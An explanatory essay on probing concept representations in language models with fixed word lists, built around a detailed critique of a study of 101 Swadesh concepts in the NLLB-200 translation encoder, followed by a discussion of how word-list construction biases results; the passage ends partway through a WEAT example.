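# Testing concept representations in language models with small fixed word lists, and whether the results generalise

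## How a word list is used to study a model's concepts

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, usually the next word from the words before it. The network represents each word as a long list of numbers, which capture much of what it has learned about how people use the word and what it means. To study how a model represents concepts, researchers often give it a short fixed list of words, record the numbers for each one, and check which words have similar numbers. Some lists contain 11 colour terms, while others contain about 100 basic words such as "hand" and "water", or 171 words for emotions.

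The list is the study's item set, and each word on it (in some studies each sentence or image) is an item. The population of items is everything the researcher's claim covers. A study of 11 colour terms may make a claim about only those 11, in which case the item set is the whole population. More often the claim is about colour words or concepts in general, so the result also has to hold for words the study didn't test.

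### From a word to a vector

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. GPT-3, for example, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics" (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). The model swaps each token for a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Almost all current models use the Transformer design, in which each layer has two parts. The attention part adds a weighted mix of information from other tokens to the current token's vector. The feed-forward part then works on each token's vector separately and adds its own result. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines the vector at a given layer as the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Researchers call this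 running sum the residual stream and its values activations. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 values per token at each layer, so a three-token word yields 393,216 numbers.

Older systems such as Word2Vec stored one fixed vector per word. In a Transformer, a word's vector depends on the text it appears in and on the layer, so the researcher has to choose both. For example, because of attention, the vector for "bank" after a few layers depends on whether "river" or "loan" came earlier in the text.

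In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) built concept vectors, each a list of values representing one concept, for 5,000 frequent English nouns in eight models. They put each noun into a fixed question asking for its meaning, into the instructions for a word-association task, or into 50 ordinary web sentences whose activations they then averaged. If a noun spanned several tokens, they also averaged over those tokens.

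Other methods derive the vector from text that illustrates the concept, instead of from the word for it. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, made a vector for "all caps" by recording activations on a prompt in capitals and subtracting those for a control prompt. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, averaged the activations over the stories for each emotion, and subtracted the mean across emotions. Their vector for "desperate" therefore comes from stories about desperate characters, which makes it rather different from the activations at the word "desperate", though both are called concept vectors.

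### Four words, step by step

Take four items: dog, wolf, cup and stone. Put each into the same sentence, say "I saw a ___ near the house", run the model, and record the activations at one layer. Suppose, with invented values, that a vector has three numbers instead of thousands. Suppose too that the tokeniser splits "wolf" in two, with activations (10, 3, 0) and (10, 1, −2), which average to (10, 2, −1). The four concept vectors are:

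- dog (10, 2, 1)
- wolf (10, 2, −1)
- cup (10, −2, 2)
- stone (10, −2, −2)

The usual measure of likeness is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their length:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v means multiplying the vectors number by number and adding the results, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The score runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 to −1 (opposite directions). It is 103/105, or 0.98, for dog and wolf, and only slightly lower, 0.88, for dog and stone, because all four words share a large first number that outweighs the others. Real activations behave in much the same way. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) splits each activation into a part common to all words and a part specific to the word, and the common part dominates the cosine unless one removes it.

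The standard remedy is centring, which subtracts the average vector. In the example the average is (10, 0, 0). After centring, the cosine for dog and wolf is 0.60 and for dog and stone −0.95. Taking 1 minus the cosine as a distance fills the table:

| | dog | wolf | cup | stone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0 | 0.40 | 1.32 | 1.95 |
| wolf | 0.40 | 0 | 1.95 | 1.32 |
| cup | 1.32 | 1.95 | 0 | 1.00 |
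| stone | 1.95 | 1.32 | 1.00 | 0 |

The result already depends on the list at this stage. Dropping "stone" and averaging over the remaining three words lowers the cosine for dog and wolf from 0.60 to 0.42, although the activations for dog and wolf have not changed. Removing one word barely changes the average of a set of thousands, but it can noticeably change the average of a set of 11.

A set of n items gives n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so four items give 6. In *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, Mathewson (2026) fed a translation model 101 basic words, which give 5,050 pairs. The distances between the words in these pairs are not independent observations, because each word appears in 100 pairs.

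Distance tables are popular because they allow comparisons between very different systems. The 4,096 values of one model cannot be matched to the 5,120 of another, or to a brain scan, but each system yields a table of the same shape for the same items. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the entries of two such tables. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) measures the distances between 180 concepts in a model layer and in a brain region, and uses the rank correlation between the two sets of distances as its score. Schiekiera and colleagues used RSA to compare a model's activations with its behaviour. The table built from its activations had an average correlation of 0.43 with a table built from its choices of related words, and 0.18 with a table built from its free associations. Centred kernel alignment and the mutual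 nearest-neighbour score are other ways to compare two systems on shared items.

### Probes and directions

In the distance table, each animal's nearest neighbour is another animal, and each object's nearest neighbour is another object. But the third number in each vector is positive for dog and cup, which belong in a house, and negative for wolf and stone. A researcher who looked only at the table would probably miss this second distinction.

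Sadeghi and Becker define a probe as a direction w in activation space, and its score for a vector h is w · h. With w = (0, 0, 1), the four words score 1, −1, 2 and −2, and a threshold at zero picks out the household items. In practice, researchers have to estimate w. They label some items, fit weights that reproduce the labels, and test the weights on items left out of the fitting. *Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) did this for 58 properties of words, from frequency to emotional tone, fitting a separate linear probe for each property at each layer of ten models.

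There is a simpler way to get a direction, which is to subtract the mean of one group from the mean of the other. For household against non-household items this gives (0, 0, 3), the same line as before. With real data the two methods generally part company. The mean difference ignores how much the items in each group vary among themselves, whereas a good probe discounts directions in which they vary a lot. (The Fisher discriminant, a classical formula for such a probe, multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the within-group covariance matrix.)

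Researchers also use directions for steering, adding a multiple of the direction to the model's activations and observing how the output changes. Sadeghi and Becker compared probing and steering for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the directions that worked best for steering were closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. The term "the truthfulness direction" is therefore ambiguous unless researchers specify whether they mean the direction for probing or for steering.

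*No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains, for studies of people, that regression estimates a weight for each feature from the data, while ordinary RSA uses a preset geometry without fitting it. RSA can miss a property that accounts for little of the overall distance, as with the household items. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives a starker case, in which two small networks that both compute parity (whether a sum is odd or even) are less similar to each other under RSA than either is to a network that computes only simple linear features.

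A probe errs in the other direction, by finding too much. With 101 items and 1,024 values per item, a linear probe can, barring coincidences, reproduce any labels on the items used to fit it, even labels from a coin toss, so a good score on those items is not by itself evidence that the model represents a concept. Even a good score on new examples may reflect memorised word identities if the same words recur, which is why researchers run control tasks with random labels, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts. A property that a probe can read may also play no part in what the model does. Millière cites work in which researchers removed readable grammatical information from a model's activations and found that removing highly readable information did not always have a large effect on the model's predictions.

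### Why the lists are short

Researchers use fixed word lists partly for experimental control. If every item is a common noun in the same slot of the same sentence, grammar and sentence length cannot explain the differences between items. Similarly, Tikhomirova and Wulff used one pool of words for all 58 properties, because if each property had its own pool, a difference between properties might only reflect a difference between pools.

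Comparing a model with people limits the word list more, because each word needs human data. The database behind Tikhomirova and Wulff's study covers between 703 and 79,671 words, depending on the property, and selecting words with good coverage across 58 of the best-covered properties left 9,966. Sofroniew and colleagues had vectors for 171 emotions, but the human ratings they used covered only 45 of these. Across those 45, an emotion's position on the main axis of variation among all 171 vectors correlated at 0.81 with how pleasant people rate it. The other 126 emotions helped determine the axis, but there were no human ratings to check their positions on it.

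Translating a word list multiplies the number of words needed. Mathewson's 101 concepts in 135 languages come to 13,635 word forms, and each further concept would need 135 more, many of them in languages with few digital resources. A standard list that linguists have already compiled is a great help, and a single researcher could probably not do without one.

How much computation a longer list needs depends a good deal on the method. Schiekiera and colleagues needed about 1.6 million trials per model to present each of 5,000 nouns as a candidate for every other noun, 16 candidates at a time. Doubling the list would roughly quadruple the trials. Extracting activations takes less computation, since the work grows only in proportion to the number of items. Tikhomirova and Wulff did this for ten models, using fifty sentences for each of 9,966 words, or about half a million sentences per model.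 For a study of English words that needs no human data, computation seems a weak reason to stop at a few dozen items.

### What a result can support

Suppose the finding is that "dog" lies closer to "wolf" than to "cup". The claims one might hang on it run from narrow to wide:

| Claim | What it says | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| These items in this model | The distances come out this way for these words in this sentence | The activations themselves |
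| Other items of the same kind | Animal words lie closer to one another than to words for objects | Animals and objects outside the item set |
| Other surrounding text | The arrangement survives a change of sentence | Several templates, or natural sentences |
| Other languages | The same holds for the words for dog, wolf and cup in Turkish or Yoruba | Translations, run separately |
| Other models | Networks with other designs and training data arrange the words alike | Those networks |
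| Human concepts | People organise these concepts in the same way | Ratings, choices or brain data for the same items |

Testing ten models on the same four words can show how the results vary between models, but not whether they hold for other words.

The phrase "other models" is imprecise. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) defines a model instance by its architecture, parameters and training data, and asks what would count as a representative sample of instances. Trott followed one simple component, an attention head that attends to the preceding token, through training runs that differed in model size and random starting values. The component appeared at about the same point in training in nearly every run, but its place in the network varied, so a finding may generalise to other models in some respects but not in others.

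A single study can also add new words and test new models. Lindsey used 50 concepts to test whether Claude models detect when a researcher adds a concept vector to their activations. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, kept those 50, added 771 more, and tested two open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Keeping the original concepts was sensible, because if they had replaced both the concepts and the models, nobody could have told which change caused a different result.

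The emotion study shows that a probe can pass the usual test on held-out items and still fail on natural text. Besides the 171 vectors, Sofroniew and colleagues trained a probe to identify which of 15 emotions a character in a dialogue was feeling, even when the character hid it. They held back a tenth of the dialogues as a test. The probe was right on 39% to 83% of these, depending on the type of scenario, compared with 6.7% for guessing. But when they ran it over a large collection of natural documents, the highest-scoring passages had little discernible emotional content. They suggest that the probe may have learned quirks of the dialogues they had generated. The 171 story-based vectors did better on this test, responding most strongly to natural passages that fitted the emotion. These results all came from Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (Hong, 2026), a separate study,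 found that the main effects also appear in the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

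## A worked case: 101 basic words in a translation model

The word for water is "water" in English, "su" in Turkish and "omi" in Yoruba. Mathewson wanted to know whether a translation model's vectors for such words depend mainly on the meaning or on the language. He published his study in March 2026 and a much revised version in November. Both versions use the same model and list of basic words, but the later one has many more controls, and several conclusions changed.

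### The model and the words

The model is NLLB-200 (for "No Language Left Behind"), which Meta built to translate directly among 200 languages. *Scaling neural machine translation to 200 languages* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta trained it on pairs of sentences with the same meaning, including more than 1.1 billion new pairs mined from the web. An encoder turns the source sentence into vectors, and a decoder writes the translation from them. Mathewson looked only at the encoder, in a small version with 600 million parameters that Meta had distilled from (trained to imitate) the full model of 54.5 billion. This encoder has 12 layers and represents each token with 1,024 values.

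The items are 101 meanings from a Swadesh list, which linguists use to compare languages. They cover body parts, relatives, natural phenomena, common actions and pronouns. Mathewson dropped six languages whose vectors were extreme outliers, which left 135.

He recorded every word both in a sentence and alone. For the sentence version, he put the word into the English sentence "I saw a ___ near the river", labelled the input as being in the word's own language, and averaged the activations over the word's tokens. The Turkish input was therefore "I saw a su near the river". The project's website, *Probing Conceptual Universals in a 200-Language Neural Translator*, describes this carrier sentence as translated into each language, but the November paper says explicitly that it stayed in English. The difference matters a good deal for the main result.

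### Splitting a vector into parts

Mathewson models the vector for concept c in language ℓ as a sum of four parts:

e(c, ℓ) = ē + μ(c) + λ(ℓ) + ε(c, ℓ)

Here ē is the average of all the vectors, μ(c) is what the concept adds in every language, λ(ℓ) is what the language adds to every word, and ε(c, ℓ) is the remainder. The concept parts sum to zero over the list, and the language parts sum to zero over the languages, which makes the split unique.

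An invented example with one value per word shows the arithmetic:

| | water | stone | mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 32 | 16 | 24 |
| Turkish | 18 | 14 | 16 |
| mean | 25 | 15 | 20 |

The overall mean is 20. "Water" adds 5 and English adds 4, so the predicted value for English "water" is 29. The actual value is 32, which leaves a residual of 3. Squaring each part and adding over the four cells gives 100 for concepts, 64 for languages and 36 for residuals, so concepts account for 50% of the variance, languages for 32% and residuals for 18%.

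To measure how well the vectors separate concepts, Mathewson divides the average distance between words for different concepts by the average distance between words for the same concept. A ratio of 1 means that translations are no closer to each other than unrelated words. He uses 1 minus the cosine as the distance, but plain differences are enough for the example. The two words for water are 14 apart and the two words for stone are 2 apart, an average of 8. The four pairs with different meanings are 16, 4, 18 and 2 apart, an average of 10, so the ratio is 1.25. Subtracting 24 from the English values and 16 from the Turkish ones puts both same-meaning pairs 6 apart. The other pairs still average 10, so the ratio rises to 1.67.

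The idea is older than this study. *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* (2020) proposed that a sentence vector in mBERT, an early multilingual model, is the sum of a language part and a meaning part, and estimated the language part as the mean vector of sentences in that language. *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2022) found that 88 languages occupy similar subspaces of another model, XLM-R, once each language's mean is subtracted. Mathewson applied the method to more languages and to a model trained for translation.

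### What subtracting the language did

| | In the English sentence | Word alone |
|---|---|---|
| Variance due to concept | 64.4% | 44.7% |
| Variance due to language | 3.8% | 25.7% |
| Residual variance | 31.8% | 29.6% |
| Ratio before subtracting language means | 2.25 | 1.15 |
| Ratio after | 2.69 | 2.46 |

For words alone, the ratio is 1.15, only a little above the 1.01 from shuffling the concept labels. Subtracting each language's mean multiplies the ratio by 2.14. The increase is slightly larger, at 2.27 times, for languages that share no script, so shared spelling can't explain it.

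With the English sentence, the gain is only 1.19 times, the figure given in the March version. Mathewson concluded then that a substantial part of the raw geometry reflects the language. His later variance figures show that language accounts for very little in the English sentence, because the surrounding English words had already pulled the vectors together through attention. The bare words are a better test of the additive model because they still carry the shift it is supposed to describe.

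The project's website contains a prediction that centring would at least double the ratio. The English-sentence result missed this by a wide margin and the bare-word result meets it. I would be wrong to count that as a clean confirmation, 

since the bare-word figure appeared only after the first one had fallen short. There is also a mechanical element. The language means come from the same 101 words that the ratio then scores, and removing any real shift is bound to help. A stricter check would estimate a language's mean from half the list and subtract it from the other half.

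After the language part is removed, concepts account for about 67% of the remaining variance for words in the English sentence and 60% for bare words, which is why the two ratios are so close. The residual is nearly a third of the total variance in both cases. Mathewson argues that it isn't just noise, because related words deviate together. If "man" is shifted from its expected place in a language, "woman" tends to be shifted the same way. The average cosine between the residuals of related words is 0.17 in the English sentence and 0.23 for bare words, compared with about zero for unrelated words.

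The main result also holds in other models. *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same subtraction to InternVL, a model that handles images as well as text. Over 45 language pairs, the subtraction increased the gap in cosine between matching and non-matching meanings from 0.18 to 0.66. But a nearest-vector search already found the right counterpart of an English item about 97% of the time before the subtraction. The language shift in that model therefore changes the size of the cosines much more than which items are neighbours.

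### Which concepts converge

For each concept, Mathewson also computed a convergence score, the average cosine between its vectors over all pairs of languages. If the cosines for "water" were 0.9 between English and Turkish, 0.8 between English and Yoruba and 0.7 between Turkish and Yoruba, the score would be 0.8. The 135 languages give 9,045 pairs per concept. Before taking cosines, he centred the vectors and removed the three directions along which they vary most. This correction lowers the scores but hardly changes their order (the rank correlation with the uncorrected scores is 0.99).

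The corrected scores average 0.58. "Night" scores highest, at 0.91, and "louse" was last in the March ranking. Words for people average 0.77, words for nature 0.72 and pronouns 0.45. The eight semantic categories explain 25.4% of the variance in convergence, so most of the variance lies within categories. The effect of category gets stronger after controlling for word length and the number of tokens. Some words score low because they have several meanings in English, such as "bark", "lie" and "fly", and a translation may pick up only one of them.

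The English sentence is probably not the main cause of the category effect. "I saw a ___ near the river" suits a noun far better than a pronoun, but the concepts rank in much the same order when the words are tested alone, with a rank correlation of 0.87. The sentence does raise the average score, from 0.45 to 0.58. In March, Mathewson misread the test of this difference, reporting no significant change despite a p-value of about 10⁻²⁸, which indicates a significant one. The November version treats the rise as real.

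Convergence also depends on the layer. In a subset of 39 languages, average convergence without the correction rises from 0.35 in the first layer to 0.86 in the eleventh, then falls to 0.80 in the last. The March version had described a steady rise to the end. Most of the study's results come from the last layer, slightly past the peak.

### Are the Swadesh words special?

Swadesh chose meanings that he expected to be stable and to resist borrowing. Mathewson tested whether the vectors for these meanings are also more similar across languages than those for other words. In the 39-language subset, the result depended on the comparison words. The averages below are uncorrected cosines, which is why the list scores 0.80 here and 0.58 above.

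| Comparison | Swadesh words | Other words | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 101 against 60 modern words | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1.000 |
| All 101 against 60 control nouns | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.087 |
| 52 Swadesh nouns against 60 control nouns | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.004 |
| 52 Swadesh nouns against 52 tangible control nouns | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.0007 |

The tests are one-sided and check only for greater convergence among the Swadesh words, so a large gap in the opposite direction gives a p-value of 1. Two-sided tests would roughly double the other three p-values.

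The modern words include "telephone", "coffee" and "radio", which many languages have borrowed from one another. Their spellings overlap twice as much as those of the Swadesh words (0.26 against 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1), so the model often reads nearly the same tokens in different languages. This overlap is a good reason to reject the comparison, and it also shows that a high convergence score needn't reflect a shared concept.

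Mathewson then built a set of 60 nouns that are not loanwords, such as "hammer", "basket" and "spider". The full list had no significant advantage over these controls. The March version still described the list's convergence as "commensurate with or exceeding" that of the controls, and took this as consistent with Swadesh's idea. In November he pointed out that the comparison was unfair to the list because it contains pronouns and verbs, while the controls are all nouns. Comparing only the list's nouns with the controls is sensible and produced a significant advantage for the list, but he made this restriction after seeing the weaker result.

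A further analysis found that token count accounted for the Swadesh nouns' advantage in convergence. They average 1.73 tokens per word, compared with 2.21 for the control nouns. Mathewson regards token count as the mechanism, because languages tend to have short, simple words for common meanings and the model represents short words more consistently. One could equally call it a confound, since any set of short, common nouns might then do as well as Swadesh's. Consistent with this, *Where meanings converge and diverge* (2026) reports that more frequent words differ less between languages, based on 81 languages and two other encoders, although it measures frequency only in English.

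Another problem is that the control words may be mistranslated. *Probing Conceptual Universals in a 200-Language Neural Translator* reports that an AI system translated the non-Swadesh words and that native speakers had not yet checked the results. Wrong translations would lower the controls' convergence and exaggerate the Swadesh list's advantage. On this evidence, the Swadesh nouns do converge more than these particular control nouns, but there is only weak support for the claim that they do so because their meanings are universal.

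### Concepts that share a word

A stronger result concerns colexification, the use of one word for two meanings, as in the many languages that have a single word for "foot" and "leg". The CLICS³ database records such cases across thousands of languages. Mathewson used it to check whether pairs of concepts that often share a word also have similar vectors.

In March he tested 1,431 pairs, which is the number of possible pairs among 54 concepts. Pairs that share a word in at least three language families were 0.96 standard deviations more similar than pairs that never share one. In November he used all 5,050 pairs from the 101 concepts, and the gap grew to 1.43 standard deviations.

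If a language has one word for both meanings, the model receives the same input twice and returns the same vector twice, which could explain the gap. Mathewson therefore repeated the test without identical word forms and cognates, and the gap barely changed (1.41). It was 1.26 among pairs from the same semantic category, so the similarity of words within a category, such as body parts, does not fully explain it. For bare words, the gap was 1.79.

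The evidence for a graded relationship is weaker. In March, Mathewson wrote that the model had learned a continuous scale of association, based on a rank correlation of 0.17 between similarity and the number of families that share a word. With all 5,050 pairs the correlation is 0.13, partly because 3,258 pairs never share a word and so tie at zero. Within semantic categories it is stronger, at 0.32. The very small p-values deserve less weight than the size of the gap, because the pairs are not independent.

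### Related languages

Mathewson also asked whether the model places related languages closer together. For 88 languages, he compared the distances between their vectors with the distances between the sounds of their basic words, taken from the ASJP database. The March version reported a rank correlation of 0.13, which explains about 2% of the variance. The prediction on the website had been above 0.3.

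The November version explains much of the shortfall. About 82% of the language pairs come from unrelated families, whose words differ about as much as words can, so the sound distances hardly vary and there is little for the vectors to correlate with. Among the 321 pairs from the same subfamily, the correlation is 0.65. It is still between 0.57 and 0.60 for the 53 of these pairs that use different scripts, so shared spelling is an unlikely cause. Across all pairs, bare words give a correlation of 0.24, which is still below the prediction. The encoder seems to reflect close relationships between languages, but there is little evidence that it reflects more distant ones. This result concerns traces of language history in the vectors, so it does little to support the claim that the concepts are shared.

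### Eleven colours, two readings

The study's smallest item set is 11 basic colour terms, and its interpretation changed the most. Mathewson averaged each term's vectors across the languages and computed the principal components, which are the main directions of variation. In March he saw warm colours on one side and cool colours on the other, roughly as on a colour wheel. The third component separated white, black and grey from the rest, and he called this a luminance axis.

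That name was doubtful from the start, because an axis of luminance, or brightness, should put white and black at opposite ends, with grey between them. An axis that groups all three against red, green and blue looks more like an axis of colourfulness.

In November he concentrated on the first component, which accounts for 22.8% of the variance, and rejected luminance as an explanation. He found that the component follows an order proposed by the anthropologists Brent Berlin and Paul Kay in 1969, in which languages acquire words for black and white first, then red, and purple, pink, orange and grey last. The rank correlation with their stages is 0.93 in the English sentence and 0.91 for bare words.

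These figures are high, but 11 terms are too few to rule out other explanations. Hays, Margolis and colleagues found in *Color Term Salience* (1972) that the colour terms languages acquire early also tend to be shorter and more frequent. Mathewson controlled for length, which reduced the ordinary correlation from 0.89 to 0.70, but not for frequency. An axis running from common to rare words would put the colours in much the same order. The new reading has better support than the old one because it has been quantified and checked with bare words, but the data do not yet distinguish it from an effect of frequency.

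### Relations between words

The revision also undercut a result about differences between vectors. The test was whether subtracting the vector for one concept from the vector for another, such as "fire" from "water", gives a similar direction in each language. For 22 pairs of concepts, the March version reported an average cosine of 0.84 with the mean direction, which Mathewson took as evidence of shared relations between concepts.

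But subtracting two vectors from the same language cancels the language part, leaving the difference between the two concepts plus some residual. If the concepts lie far apart, their difference is much larger than the residual, so almost any distant pair will look consistent, including "tree" and "red". In the November version, Mathewson found that consistency correlates at 0.84 with the distance between the two concepts. He then matched 15 meaningful pairs with 15 unrelated pairs of similar distance and part of speech. The meaningful pairs scored 0.82 and the unrelated ones 0.78, a difference that is only just significant (p = 0.045). The difference is much clearer after adjustment for distance, so some shared relational structure probably exists. But the original consistency score of 0.84 was poor evidence for it, because unrelated pairs score nearly as high.

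### The author's case, and its limits

The language shift, the ranking of concepts by category and the link with colexification held up best in the revision. All three use the whole list and also appear with bare words. The special status of the Swadesh words, the luminance axis and the raw consistency of differences held up much worse. The luminance axis was based on 11 terms, and the consistency of differences on 22 pairs.

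Mathewson emphasises the additive model most. He argues that it explains why earlier researchers disagreed about how language-neutral multilingual models are. In his account, words that share surrounding text look neutral from the start, while isolated words look strongly separated until one removes the language shift. He also sees a parallel with brain-imaging studies of bilinguals, which found a common core of meaning that each language modulates. In the March version, he calls such parallels structural analogies and does not claim that the mechanism is the same.

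The full NLLB-200 model, which sends each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks, provides further support. Costa-jussà and colleagues found that the choice of subnetwork in the last encoder layer hardly depends on the language. However, their model learned from translations, so its training should produce some agreement between languages.

Mathewson lists several limits. The carrier sentence mixes English with another language, which is unusual input, while bare words give the model no context to resolve ambiguous meanings. He recommends averaging over natural sentences in each language instead. The tokeniser splits words in some scripts into more pieces than words in others, which can add noise to their vectors. The model learned only from text, so any match with human colour perception must come from how people use words.

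He also found that the 40 languages with the most training data are closer to the common structure than the other 95, so some of the variation between languages may reflect how much training data each had. All the results come from one distilled checkpoint. Mathewson proposes testing the versions with 1.3, 3.3 and 54.5 billion parameters next, which would show whether the separation of concepts depends on the model's size, but those tests would still use the same 101 words.

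## How the choice of items changes the result

Mathewson's 101 words derive from lists that linguists compiled to work out when languages split from one another. Other studies of language models take their items from 1970s psychology experiments or from earlier papers on bias. The people who compiled these lists chose words to suit their own purposes, and those choices can affect the result when researchers use the words to test a model.

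### Lists made for dating languages

Morris Swadesh thought that languages replace their basic words at a roughly constant rate, so the share of old words still in use could serve as a clock. In 1952 Swadesh reported that modern English had kept 85% of the Old English words on a list of 215 meanings after about 1,000 years. Modern Spanish had kept 70% of the classical Latin words after about 2,000 years. If a share c survives for t thousand years, the rate per thousand years is

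r = c^(1/t)

For Spanish this is the square root of 0.70, or 0.84, nearly the English rate. Across twelve such histories, the rate r ranged from 0.76 to 0.85, though five of them start from Latin.

Estimating when languages split from how much their vocabulary has changed requires meanings that almost every language has a word for. Swadesh wanted these meanings to be "universal and non-cultural", familiar to every member of a society, and easy to match with a simple term in most languages. He recommended dropping 15 of the 215 items on his list, including "brother", "dance" and "work", because they caused trouble in many language groups. Some cultures divide "work" into several finer meanings. He also replaced "speak" with "say", which tends to change less.

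Stability became the main criterion three years later. The 1955 article ranked all 215 meanings by the percentage of words for each that had survived across languages, according to *Concept list Swadesh 1955 215* in Concepticon, a database of word lists. The famous list of 100 consists of the 92 most stable meanings and eight additions, according to Concepticon's *Concept list Swadesh 1955 100*.

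The retention rates show the effect of this selection. *Investigations in Item Stability* (Arnold, 2012) gives early estimates of about 86% per thousand years for the 100-item list and 80% for the 200-item list. If the shorter list were exactly half of the longer one, the omitted words would have a rate of about 74%. Applying the 100-item rate to vocabulary in general would therefore overstate how well words are retained. The rate also did not hold across languages. Bergsland and Vogt found in 1962 that Icelandic, Georgian and Armenian had kept about 95% to 98% of the 100 words per thousand years.

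Stability here means that a language keeps the same word for a meaning. Arnold distinguishes this from resistance to borrowing, which concerns only replacement by a foreign word. For example, English replaced "hound" with "dog" as its general term, but borrowed neither word. Both properties are different from having a similar meaning in different languages, because a language could replace its word for water without changing how its speakers think about water.

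### A list built from loanword data

The Leipzig-Jakarta list of 2009 is based on much more data. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology recruited 41 linguists or teams, each specialising in one language, to supply words for a fixed list of 1,460 meanings and record which were loans. Borrowing varied widely by subject. *Loanwords in the world's languages* (Matras 2012), a review of the project's handbook, gives average loan rates of 41.2% for words about religion and belief, 14.2% for the body and 11.0% for sense and perception. The rate was 31.2% for nouns and 14.0% for verbs.

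The editors chose the 100 meanings by combining four scores, rather than by borrowing alone. The scores measure whether a word is a loan, how old it is, whether it breaks down into smaller parts, and how many languages have a word for the meaning. The third score corrects for compounds. Languages rarely borrow a word for "mother-in-law" or "day after tomorrow", mainly because they tend to build one out of words they already have. Without some correction, such compounds would get onto the list for the wrong reason.

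When the list is used on a language model, the correction has the side effect of favouring words with few tokens, because words without smaller parts tend to be short. Low token counts accounted for the Swadesh nouns' advantage in Mathewson's study. Swadesh's own preference for "simple terms" also favours such words.

The two lists of 100 share 62 meanings. The newer list adds "ant", "navel" and "rope", among others, and omits "sun", "moon" and "two". Rerunning a study with the 38 new meanings would take little work and would help show whether a result depends on particular words. It would provide only weak evidence about whether the result holds for concepts in general, because both lists favour meanings that most languages express with a simple, long-established word.

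The starting pool of meanings also affects the result. In a preliminary ranking of the most borrowed meanings, "kangaroo" came first, at 100%. A project member, replying to a reader in Language Log's *More on Loanword Typology* (2009), said the ranking was not very meaningful because it depended on which meanings the project had put on its list. A ranking of the least borrowed meanings also depends on the list, though this is less obvious.

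Two studies of "the Swadesh list" may also have used different items. List (2018), in *Towards a history of concept list compilation in historical linguistics*, found that many published "standard" Swadesh lists do not match any of Swadesh's early versions, because scholars had added concepts, misread their sources or copied from intermediate lists. The English labels can be ambiguous too. "You" may mean one person or several, which many languages distinguish, so two translators may supply different words for the same item. List and his collaborators compared 223 lists and matched more than 10,000 different labels to about 3,100 concepts. Mathewson's list has 101 meanings, one more than the 1955 list, so a replication needs the exact words he used.

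### The circularity, premise by premise

Suppose that translations of the Swadesh words have similar vectors in a multilingual model, and that a researcher concludes from this that concepts in general are stable across languages. The trouble with the inference is as follows:

1. The conclusion covers concepts in general, including ones such as "work" and "brother".
2. Swadesh aimed to keep only meanings that most languages can match with a simple word.
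3. Where languages divide up a meaning differently, the nearest translations differ somewhat in meaning, and a good model should give them less similar vectors.
4. The meanings he removed are therefore, on the whole, ones that would have scored low.
5. So the list would probably score well even if concepts in general varied a lot between languages, and a high score does little to show that they don't.

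In an invented example, translations of 300 out of 1,000 meanings have an average cosine of 0.8, and translations of the other 700 average 0.4, so the mean for all 1,000 is 0.52. If someone compiling a word list keeps 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, the list has 270 meanings from the first and 70 from the second, which together average 0.72. Testing all 340 instead of 100 of them would not bring the average closer to 0.52.

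The size of the effect in practice is an open question. Mathewson's full list barely outscored his control nouns, which suggests that the effect is modest. But the control nouns were also a rather favourable selection, because they name easily identified things and exclude loanwords.

The 1955 selection for stable word forms is less directly circular, because how long a word survives is different from how similar its translations are. But Arnold cites evidence that frequent words are replaced more slowly, so choosing stable meanings also means choosing frequent words, which some multilingual models represent more similarly across languages. The selection could therefore still raise scores indirectly, through word frequency.

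The list remains useful for narrower questions. If a model's vectors diverged across languages even for "water" and "hand", that would be strong evidence against the general claim. Researchers can also use the same words to compare layers, models or methods, as Mathewson did when he subtracted each language's average. They can compare the vectors with data that weren't used to choose the words, such as colexification records. They can also limit the claim to basic vocabulary, in which case Swadesh's criteria for choosing words become part of the definition of the population.

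### Swapping words in an association test

Work on bias provides the most direct evidence of what happens when researchers swap one reasonable list for another. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) in 2017 to measure whether one group of words is closer than another to, say, pleasant words. For a word w and two lists of attribute words A and B, define

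s(w, A, B) = average cosine of w with A − average cosine of w with B

The test statistic for two target lists X and Y is the sum of s over the words in X minus the sum of s over the words in Y.

Suppose a test compares the flowers "rose" and "tulip" with the insects "wasp" and "moth", scoring each word by how much more strongly it is associated with pleasant words than with unpleasant ones. The scores are 0.20 for "rose", 0.10 for "tulip", −0.15 for "wasp" and −0.05 for "moth". The test statistic is the flowers' total minus the insects' total, or 0.30 − (−0.20) = 0.50. The four words can be divided between the two groups in six ways, and p is the share of these divisions that give a statistic at least as high as the real one. Only the real division reaches 0.50, so p is 1/6. If "butterfly", which scores 0.15, replaces "moth", the statistic drops to 0.30. Grouping "butterfly" with "rose" gives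 0.40, so p doubles to 1/3.

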